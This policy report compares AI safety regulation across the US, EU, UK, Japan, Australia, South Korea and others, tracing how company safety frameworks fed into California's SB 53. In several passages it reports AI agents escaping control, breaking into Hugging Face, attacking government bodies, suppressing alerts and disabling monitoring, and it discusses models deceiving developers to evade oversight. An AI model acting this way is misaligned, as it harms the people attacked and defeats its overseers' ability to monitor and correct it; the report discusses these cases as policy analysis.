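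Company safety frameworks can't have been the model for the July 2023 promises, because Anthropic published the first one two months later. They are a more plausible source for the 2026 accord. Anthropic's 2025 framework already combined internal oversight with a yearly outside review and reports to the board. OpenAI set up a board committee on safety in 2024. Both companies tested for biological and chemical dangers, which the accord also names.

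The same structure is common in corporate finance, so these similarities don't prove that anyone copied a framework. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of American public companies to assess their own financial controls, and larger companies must also have an outside auditor check them. A committee of independent directors oversees the audit. From 2017 to 2020, Clayton chaired the agency that enforces these rules, but Trump announced the task force only after the companies had signed. In finance, these checks are legal duties, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

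The accord includes the management side of the frameworks but leaves out their central idea, the if-then commitment. Its four layers contain no capability threshold and no promise to pause. An auditor could find that a company's controls work as designed, even though the company designed them for a much less dangerous model. An if-then commitment would at least require the company to ask whether its safeguards were still adequate for the model.

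### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the newsletter Transformer judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before, but noted that it would still need Trump's signature.

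President Trump's position on AI regulation is unclear. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they don't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). If he vetoed an AI bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of the votes in each house, so Democrats would need many Republicans to join them.

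The accord might make a compromise easier. Its signatories have already accepted the four layers and the possibility of turning them into law, so they would find it awkward to call the same steps unworkable if a bill required them. Republicans might ask in return that federal law override state laws. That trade would be good for safety only if the federal duties were at least as strict as the state duties they replaced, and the accord's one page of text gives little basis for judging whether they would be.

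Congress can also issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, without passing a law. From January, Democrats will chair the committees with this power, and WilmerHale expects them to use it on AI. A committee could ask each signatory for its auditor's contract, its new internal standards and the minutes of its board committee, and the president could not veto the request.

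## What have other governments chosen?

Most frontier developers are American, so other governments have to influence companies based abroad. Their main joint attempt to do so is the Seoul commitments of May 2024. At home, these governments have chosen very differently. Britain, for example, still has no AI bill, while South Korea has a law with binding duties.

### The Seoul commitments

Nine of the 16 organisations that made the commitments have their headquarters in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined in February 2025: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax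 and 01.AI from China. None of the 20 has its headquarters in Britain, Japan, Australia or India. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google.

The organisations promised three outcomes:

1. **They manage severe risks.** Each sets thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explains how it will stay below them. If it can't, it will not develop or release the model at all.
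2. **They are accountable.** Each assigns people and resources to keep the first promise.
3. **They are open with outsiders.** Each publishes how it is carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal trade secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

To show how they were doing this, they promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

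METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. After Anthropic adopted it, the British government encouraged other developers to write similar policies for its AI summit at Bletchley Park that November. Six months later, the Seoul text contained the main parts of Anthropic's design, including the promise to stop if safeguards fell short. It also repeated, almost item by item, the eight promises that companies had made to the White House in 2023.

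The Seoul version was looser than Anthropic's policy. It set no testing schedule or security standard, and it let each company choose its own thresholds, as long as outsiders could in principle assess whether a model had crossed them. But it gave signatories without a framework a deadline for publishing one. Until then, they had simply chosen not to copy Anthropic. The three leading developers had already published frameworks, so Seoul probably made more difference to companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which published theirs around the time of the Paris summit.

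Governments promised much less than the companies did. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Government, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed their "common dedication" to cooperation on AI. The declaration did not oblige any of them to turn the companies' promises into law. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that a reporter asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

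### The United Kingdom: principles before a bill

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to bring in binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won the election but has not introduced a bill and has no timetable for one. The Open Rights Group's campaign petition *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026) blames the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, for giving in to pressure from large technology companies.

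Britain relies on existing regulators. At least 13 of them deal with AI, but none exclusively, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, but only with the developers' agreement. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to open their systems for testing before release, but three had not yet done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cites.

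Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the lack of a bill at Labour's 2026 conference. Narayan argued that Britain doesn't have the energy or data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Narayan would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material may face a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. British copyright law also does little about a model trained in California and sold in London.

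Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a different reason on November 30, 2026. Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that countries should first agree on common principles, and indicated that national legislation should follow. The prime minister proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

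- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it away from bad actors.

Burnham said these experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the Liaison Committee's official transcript, *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). Burnham also read out a warning from AISI that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the institute called this highly uncertain. Three days earlier, hackers had attacked the computers of the department that pays benefits, apparently using AI. Some people at the AI companies had told Burnham that governments needed to intervene.

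The government hopes to agree the compact at a summit in November 2027. By then the companies may have released several more generations of models. Burnham accepted that governments might need to introduce safeguards sooner, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The four guardrails are also vaguer than the Seoul commitments, because they contain no thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model. AISI plans to publish more detailed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The compact's main advantage is that the promise would come from governments, which can pass laws.

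Twelve days before Burnham spoke, a House of Commons committee had set out the case against waiting. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British policy. Ministers have no legal power to see a model before release, to make developers report incidents, or to stop a release. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any of these, and it leaves the government unable to overrule a developer that disagrees with AISI that a model is dangerous. The committee recommended specific laws to close the gaps and a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

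A cyber security bill before Parliament shows one of the gaps. It would require a water company to report a serious attack within 24 hours, but the developer of the AI model that carried out the attack would have no matching duty to report what it knew.

Other parliamentarians want to go further. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, and that the government said a ban was not the right approach.

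### Japan: a legal duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025 to encourage people to develop and use AI. The act set up a headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to write a national AI plan, which the cabinet approved that December. Businesses that use or supply AI must cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies advice and guidance.

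The act sets no penalty for a company that refuses to cooperate, so the duty falls between a voluntary commitment and a mandate. A company that ignores official advice technically breaks the law but risks only its reputation and its relations with ministries. Existing laws on copyright, privacy and crime still apply.

Japan's government said it needed the law because the country had fallen behind and many people were anxious about AI. An official survey published in 2024 found that 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. Government advisers concluded in early 2025 that Japan should regulate only risks that companies could not be expected to deal with voluntarily.

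Japanese newspapers think they have found one of those risks. Many websites carry a standard instruction for automated programs not to copy their pages, but programs can ignore it. In August 2025 the publishers Nikkei and Asahi Shimbun sued Perplexity, an American AI search company, alleging that it had copied their articles despite such an instruction. Japan's newspaper association had already asked for stronger legal protection. The publishers have a financial interest in the result, but copyright law at least allowed them to sue. Nobody in Japan has a similar claim against a developer that is careless in testing whether its AI could help someone make biological weapons, if the developer has not yet caused any harm.

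For the most advanced models, Japan's official guidelines draw on a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023, when Japan chaired the group. The code recommends that developers publish their policies for managing risk, so the guidelines also support company safety frameworks without requiring them.

### Australia: mandatory guardrails that became a plan

In September 2024 Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for advanced general-purpose models. The guardrails included testing before release, human oversight and record-keeping. At the same time, the government published a voluntary standard that companies could follow immediately.

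The first nine guardrails were the same in both documents. The tenth mandatory guardrail would have required companies to undergo an assessment to show that they complied, while the tenth voluntary one asked them to consult the people their AI affects. The government therefore asked every company to take the same nine precautions, but planned to require proof of compliance only where the guardrails were mandatory.

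Australia never passed its proposed law on mandatory AI guardrails. The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the proposal and relied on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise them. The government argued that Australia already had strong laws that apply to AI, and it wanted to attract investment. The Productivity Commission, its economic adviser, had estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. The commission had also advised ministers to pause the guardrails until they had checked existing laws for gaps.

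Husic, who had lost his post by then, argued for a single AI act instead of separate repairs to many laws. The Productivity Commission's order of work is sensible if the gaps are small and the harms come slowly, but it is riskier for frontier models. According to Breese, by October 2026 there were increasing reports that AI agents from American laboratories had attacked government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. Australian law can punish some attacks after they happen, but the plan did not require developers to test their agents or to warn Australia when one escapes.

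### South Korea: binding duties and small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI or with "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring, lending and medical care. Companies that supply high-impact systems must also manage the risks, provide for human oversight and keep records.

Developers of the largest models have separate duties. They must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. These duties resemble a company safety framework, except that the developer reports to the ministry and doesn't have to publish anything. The ministry set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same figure as in California, and added further conditions. When the law took effect, the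 ministry believed that no existing model met them all, so the strictest duties initially applied to no developer.

The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order a company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is a fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, a grace period that is still running in December 2026. For now, the bad publicity from defying a legal order is a bigger threat to a large developer than the fine.

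The government says the act will build trust in AI and help South Korea become one of the world's three leading AI powers. Its domestic critics disagree about what is wrong with it. In a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups shortly before the law took effect, almost none had a formal plan for complying. Minbyun, an association of human-rights lawyers, objected that the law mainly protects "users", such as hospitals or banks that buy an AI system, and does too little for the patients or borrowers they use it to assess.

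### Seven countries compared

| Country | Main instrument | Who writes the content? | Who checks? | Sanction | Does it mention company frameworks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Principles for existing regulators, and voluntary testing | Government and regulators | At least 13 regulators, and AISI if developers agree | Only under existing laws | Yes, through the Seoul commitments |
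| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Parliament, with detail in official plans and guidelines | Government, which can investigate and advise | None in the act | Yes, through guidelines based on the G7 code |
| Australia | National AI Plan, 2025 | Government | Existing regulators, with advice from a safety institute | Only under existing laws | It does not require them |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Parliament, with detail in a decree | Science ministry | Orders, and fines of up to 30 million won | It requires a similar system for the largest models |
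| India | AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | A committee that the IT ministry appointed | Existing regulators | Only under existing laws | It encourages voluntary frameworks in general |
| Canada | Voluntary code for generative AI, 2023 | Government, after consultation | Nobody with legal powers under the code | None in the code | Yes, signatories promise to have a risk-management framework |
| China | Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Seven government agencies | The company first, then the internet regulator | Orders to correct or suspend a service, and penalties under other laws | No |

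India's guidelines favour innovation over restraint, on the ground that existing laws already cover many of the risks. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, has criticised the government for relying on voluntary measures. But Deccan Herald reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI at the G20 summit in Johannesburg, a year before Burnham proposed one, and said that AI systems affecting life or security must be "auditable".

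Canada's government introduced a bill in 2022 that would have imposed mandatory rules on AI, but it died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister that May, said Canada should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation so that the economy could benefit. When the government held a 30-day consultation on a new AI strategy later that year, civil-society groups complained that it was too short and favoured industry.

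China is the clearest case of approval before release. A company must assess any public generative AI service that could influence public opinion and file the results with the internet regulator. Under a technical document from 2024, at least 90% of the service's answers to 1,000 sampled questions must be acceptable. This shows that a government can set a numerical test for AI, but the questions are mostly about forbidden political content, discrimination and similar problems with what a model says. They reveal little about whether it could help someone build a weapon. The rules also exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. Officials say they want to balance development with security. In 2024, Chinese legal scholars, including Zhang Linghan, published their own draft of a general AI law to replace the country's scattered rules.

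### Do countries without frontier developers face a different choice?

A country that hosts a frontier developer can require it to test a model before anyone in the world uses it. Other countries can control mainly what the company does in their own markets. Australia could ban the sale of an untested model, but that would not stop a criminal abroad from using the model against an Australian hospital.

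The Seoul commitments also favour host countries. Companies promised that if they couldn't publish information, they would share it with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they have their headquarters. Britain has partly made up for this by building an institute whose testing is useful to developers. But a developer can stop cooperating with a foreign institute more easily than it can move its headquarters.

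Control over access to its customers gives a country some influence over foreign AI companies. South Korea requires large ones to appoint a local representative, so that officials have someone to deal with. The amount of influence depends on the size of the country's market. A developer that earns $200 million a year in a country would probably accept a rule that costs it $50 million a year, but it might leave if the rule cost $300 million. The European Union can ask for more because its market is much larger.

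The argument about losing an international race is weaker for countries that are not leading it. Australia has no lead in frontier models to lose by regulating them strictly, though it might lose investment in data centres or get new models later than other countries. Many harms also happen in the country where people use AI, so a national law on automated hiring works equally well whether the model was built at home or abroad.

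The seven countries show no simple link between hosting a Seoul signatory's headquarters and having binding rules. Britain, Japan, Australia and India host none, and they have not put enforceable safety duties on frontier developers. Of the three countries that host signatories, South Korea and China have binding rules, while Canada chose a voluntary code. China's rules probably stem more from its government's control of public speech than from the presence of AI companies.

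Countries without leading developers have the most to gain from an international agreement, but it would protect them only if the countries where those developers are based joined. The British business committee notes that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models. In September 2026 both countries joined the rest of the G20 in backing existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The Manchester Compact doesn't require a new regulator, so both countries could sign it without changing that position. But it calls for independent experts to check developers, and the United States and China would have to allow those checks.

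## How did company frameworks become law?

In 2023, safety frameworks were voluntary for developers. California now requires large developers to publish one and follow it, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice accept a similar duty. All three sets of rules take their basic structure from company frameworks and let each company decide how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

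### From Anthropic's policy to three sets of rules

The British government took up the idea first. In October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it issued guidance on nine practices for frontier developers, with "responsible capability scaling" at the top of the list. The Seoul commitments followed in May 2024. Lawmakers who later drafted binding rules could point to a practice that most leading developers had promised to adopt.

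Europe's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but gives little detail on how. The Code of Practice, which experts wrote later, turns this duty into something very like a company framework. A developer that signs it sets tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, then tests the model against them, applies safeguards and names the people responsible.

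California turned company frameworks into law on its second attempt. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator, proposed SB 1047, which would have created a state board to oversee safety rules and auditing standards for very expensive models. Governor Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. They reported in June 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach they recommended as letting companies design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put that advice into law. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis written for legislators, called the bill "very light-touch".

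The best evidence that the frameworks influenced SB 53 is in the act's opening findings. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text that Newsom signed. In it, the legislature credits the major developers with having voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice, but complains that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The law was meant to require every large developer to do what some already did. Anthropic says its own policy helped to inform the rules in California, New York and Europe. The company has an interest in taking credit, but the findings largely support its claim about California.

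New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. That version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it on December 19, 2025, only after lawmakers agreed to change it. The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. Illinois has since passed a frontier law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

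### What the three sets of rules require

| | EU Code of Practice (safety and security chapter) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for developers that have over $500 million in revenue | Much the same definitions, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
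| Main duties | Keep a framework, report to the Commission on each model, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Publish and follow a framework, and publish a report with each new model | Publish and follow a framework, and file disclosures with the state |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
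| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Enforcement so far | The Commission has had its powers for four months | A watchdog has publicly alleged one breach, which OpenAI denies | None, because the duties haven't started |

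The law firm Davis Polk summarises New York's main requirement as a duty to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework. New York differs most from California in letting its financial regulator write further rules, which could fill in details the legislature left out. California's legislature considered letting the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers, but the final act only has a state department recommend changes each year. The penalty figure comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the words about where a model operates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

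The deadlines in the table matter less than the definition of an incident. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk actually causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

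OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without killing or injuring anyone. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the break-in, and that Wiener calls this a mistake. An earlier draft defined incidents more widely, but legislators limited certain kinds to those that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly committee. The law leaves out most of AI's near misses, although aviation investigators learn a great deal from theirs.

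The fourth kind of incident is broader because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. That sounds close to the definition, but a prosecutor would also have to show deception and a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

### Which parts came from the companies?

The table lists SB 53's clauses. Most of those in the upper half of the table have a counterpart in the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published.

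| Clause | Origin | What SB 53 requires | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Company frameworks | Describe how it sets and assesses them | Where they lie |
| Evaluations | Company frameworks | Summarise the results when it releases a model | Which tests to run, and how hard to try |
| Safeguards | Company frameworks | Describe how test results lead to safeguards | Which safeguards, and how much risk may remain |
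| Protection of weights | Company frameworks | Describe its security practices | Which attackers it tries to keep out |
| Governance | Company frameworks | Describe how it makes sure that staff follow the framework | Who can approve a release |
| Outside testers | Company frameworks, loosely | Describe how it uses them, and how far they took part | Whether they do more than a token job |
| Revisions | Company frameworks | Review yearly, and publish and justify material changes within 30 days | What to change, and why |
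| Risks from internal use | Partly company frameworks | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The schedule, and the method of assessment |
| Incident reports | Added by law | Report the four kinds to the state | Whether an event seems to fit, at least at first |
| Whistleblowers | Added by law, though Anthropic had promised something similar | Don't silence or punish certain staff, and give them an anonymous channel | How the channel works |
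| Honesty | Added by law | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Nothing, though good faith is a defence |
| Fines | Added by law | Pay up to $1 million per violation | Nothing |

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to ten subjects, but according to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". For example, one company could call a model dangerous if it helps a biology student make a known pathogen, while another could do so only if the model can run an entire weapons programme. Both could comply with SB 53, but the second would have to apply its strongest safeguards much later, if ever.

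Unlike the original frameworks, SB 53 does not require a company to pause, or to hold back a model that it considers too dangerous. Signatories to the EU code, by contrast, must not proceed unless they judge the systemic risk acceptable. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can disagree and can restrict a model under the AI Act.

SB 53's whistleblower protection also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who notices a problem in another team's model has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrower eligibility to late amendments.

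### How a voluntary document becomes binding

A company that ignores its own safety policy doesn't usually break the law unless it has misled someone. SB 53 changes this by requiring each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Failing to follow the framework is one of the grounds for a penalty. Because each developer writes its own, the commitments that the state can enforce differ from one company to the next.

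Suppose a framework says that outside experts will spend 200 hours trying to get weapons instructions out of a model before its release. If the company releases the model after only 120 hours of this testing, it has broken its own rule, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty.

The company must also publish a summary of what it did to follow the framework. If it writes that the experts spent 200 hours, it has made a false statement, which is a separate violation. If it reports that they spent only 120, it gives the Attorney General evidence that it broke its framework. It is safest for the company to write that "outside experts tested the model" and leave out the hours, though someone could still ask for them.

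Now suppose the managers lower the rule first. On March 1 they cut the required testing from 200 hours to 100, and on March 2 they release the model after the same 120 hours of testing. They have until March 31 to publish the new framework and a justification. The act sets no standard for a good justification, so "our competitors test for less time" might be enough. The public faces the same model with the same testing, and the company appears to owe nothing.

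The act requires a company to publish its framework and comply with it, so a prosecutor could argue that the company must obey the published version until it publishes another. The text doesn't settle that point. Even under that reading, the company could post the new version an hour before the release.

The 30-day rule is still useful because companies have sometimes changed their frameworks without announcing it. Rivals, journalists and legislators can now compare the two versions and read the company's reason for the change. In Europe, a signatory that lowers its standards must also tell the Commission, which can decide that the new framework no longer satisfies the AI Act. California's Attorney General has no comparable power to reject a weak framework.

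#### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the duty to comply came in February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that rating required safeguards to stop the model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

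OpenAI denied breaking the law and called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models with both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for long periods. It had included this interpretation in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It believed the model lacked such autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure that and relied on indirect tests.

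Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and as far as the public knows, nobody has settled the question.

The dispute falls somewhere between the two invented cases. OpenAI explained what its rule meant only when following it would have been to the company's disadvantage. It did not admit breaking the rule, and it had not formally lowered it beforehand. Companies can often do this when they write the rules and are the first to interpret them. Vague rules make breaches harder to prove, so a law that punishes breaches gives companies a reason to write vaguely.

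### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic has dealt with this by keeping two documents. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by ability and describes how Anthropic protects its weights and responds to incidents. The RSP remained a separate, voluntary policy, which could go further than the law or differ from it.

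There is an innocent reason for the split. A legal document should state what the law requires in words a court can apply, while a company may want its voluntary policy to be more ambitious and experimental. But the split also means that the Attorney General can't necessarily enforce a promise made in the RSP.

It may not fully protect Anthropic. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, so a prosecutor could argue that the RSP is one, whatever Anthropic calls it. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything the company says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

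In theory, legal duties should lead companies to promise less, because breaking an ambitious promise becomes illegal rather than just embarrassing. A cautious lawyer would advise a company to keep its boldest goals out of the legal document.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment from the RSP in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Fear of SB 53 is unlikely to explain much of the change, though the timing fits. Anthropic attributed the rewrite to ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could manage alone. Williams and Freund largely accept its argument that a company can't sensibly slow down by itself. The maximum fine is also small for a company of Anthropic's size.

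SB 53 may have kept Anthropic's promises broader in one respect. Williams and Freund note that the company's rewritten RSP no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, so Anthropic still has to address them in its compliance framework. Two documents from one company aren't enough to establish what most firms do. A better test would compare what several developers promised before and after the law applied to them.

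### Other ways companies influenced the laws

A company can influence a law without anyone copying its documents, for example by showing that a safeguard works. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, including automatic filters against help with weapons, and later said that the cost had been reasonable. After that, a rival would have struggled to persuade legislators that such filters were impossible. Companies' experience can also limit what a law requires. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND which found that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible", and a legislator who reads that is unlikely to require it.

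Companies also supplied much of the vocabulary. SB 53 refers to thresholds, mitigations and "multiple-tiered thresholds", a phrase that describes Anthropic's safety levels well. During drafting, legislators renamed the central document from "safety and security protocols" to "frontier AI frameworks". The law adopted the companies' focus along with their terms. Like the company frameworks, it deals with catastrophes that a very capable model might cause, and it does not cover a model that discriminates against job applicants. The 10²⁶ threshold, however, came from President Biden's executive order rather than from the companies.

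Experts also carry ideas between companies and governments. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the group that advised Newsom and later worked on the Carnegie study on carrying out SB 53. He has since moved to Anthropic, according to Ziosi's list of contributors. Dean Ball, an adviser on the study, is now at OpenAI, and Michael Chen, one of its writers, has joined the California office that receives incident reports. All three did this work before they moved, so their new jobs don't prove that companies steered it.

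Lobbying left the clearest marks. The Assembly committee lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns" before the final vote:

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue at which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
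| Contractors who report problems | Protected | Not protected |

*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. But Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and three other business associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it.

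In an August letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Voluntary commitments would then have satisfied a state law. Legislators adopted a narrower provision that lets the state's emergency office accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

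A year later, OpenAI asked California to toughen the law it had opposed, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The company may have learned from the hack. It may also have preferred to help write the next version of the law, or wanted its rivals to bear the same costs it now expected anyway.

### Did the companies write their own rules?

Critics can make a strong case that company frameworks became law through SB 53, which makes each company's own policy its legal standard. Legislators removed several of the clauses that would have let outsiders judge that policy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law required companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it.

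The usual reply is that a government can sensibly require only methods that someone has tried. Even Anthropic had to replace its first fixed tests, and if legislators had invented their own in 2025, they would probably have done worse. Ziosi makes the related argument that a law requiring companies to produce evidence is a reasonable first step, because acting early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed.

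That reply justifies leaving thresholds to the companies for now, but not the changes in the table above. Auditing had already been tried. Anthropic's policy provided for a yearly outside review, and the bill would have given everyone else until 2030 to comply. The six signatories of the White House accord have since agreed to hire auditors, which suggests that the requirement was feasible. Setting a fine of $10 million also takes no more scientific knowledge than setting one of $1 million.

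Companies shaped SB 53 in two ways. The more careful developers supplied the methods, and the industry's lobbyists then helped remove much of the outside checking. But the bill also included fines, which the companies had never promised to pay, and most of their lobbyists fought it. The EU code drew on similar methods and kept more of the outside checking, including independent evaluation of many models and a regulator with the power to disagree. So a government can borrow from company frameworks without leaving the companies in charge.

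### Lawsuits after the Hugging Face break-in

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a river.

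According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported it. The state says OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under strict control, but had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were escaping. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

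OpenAI's spokesperson said that California's lawsuit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

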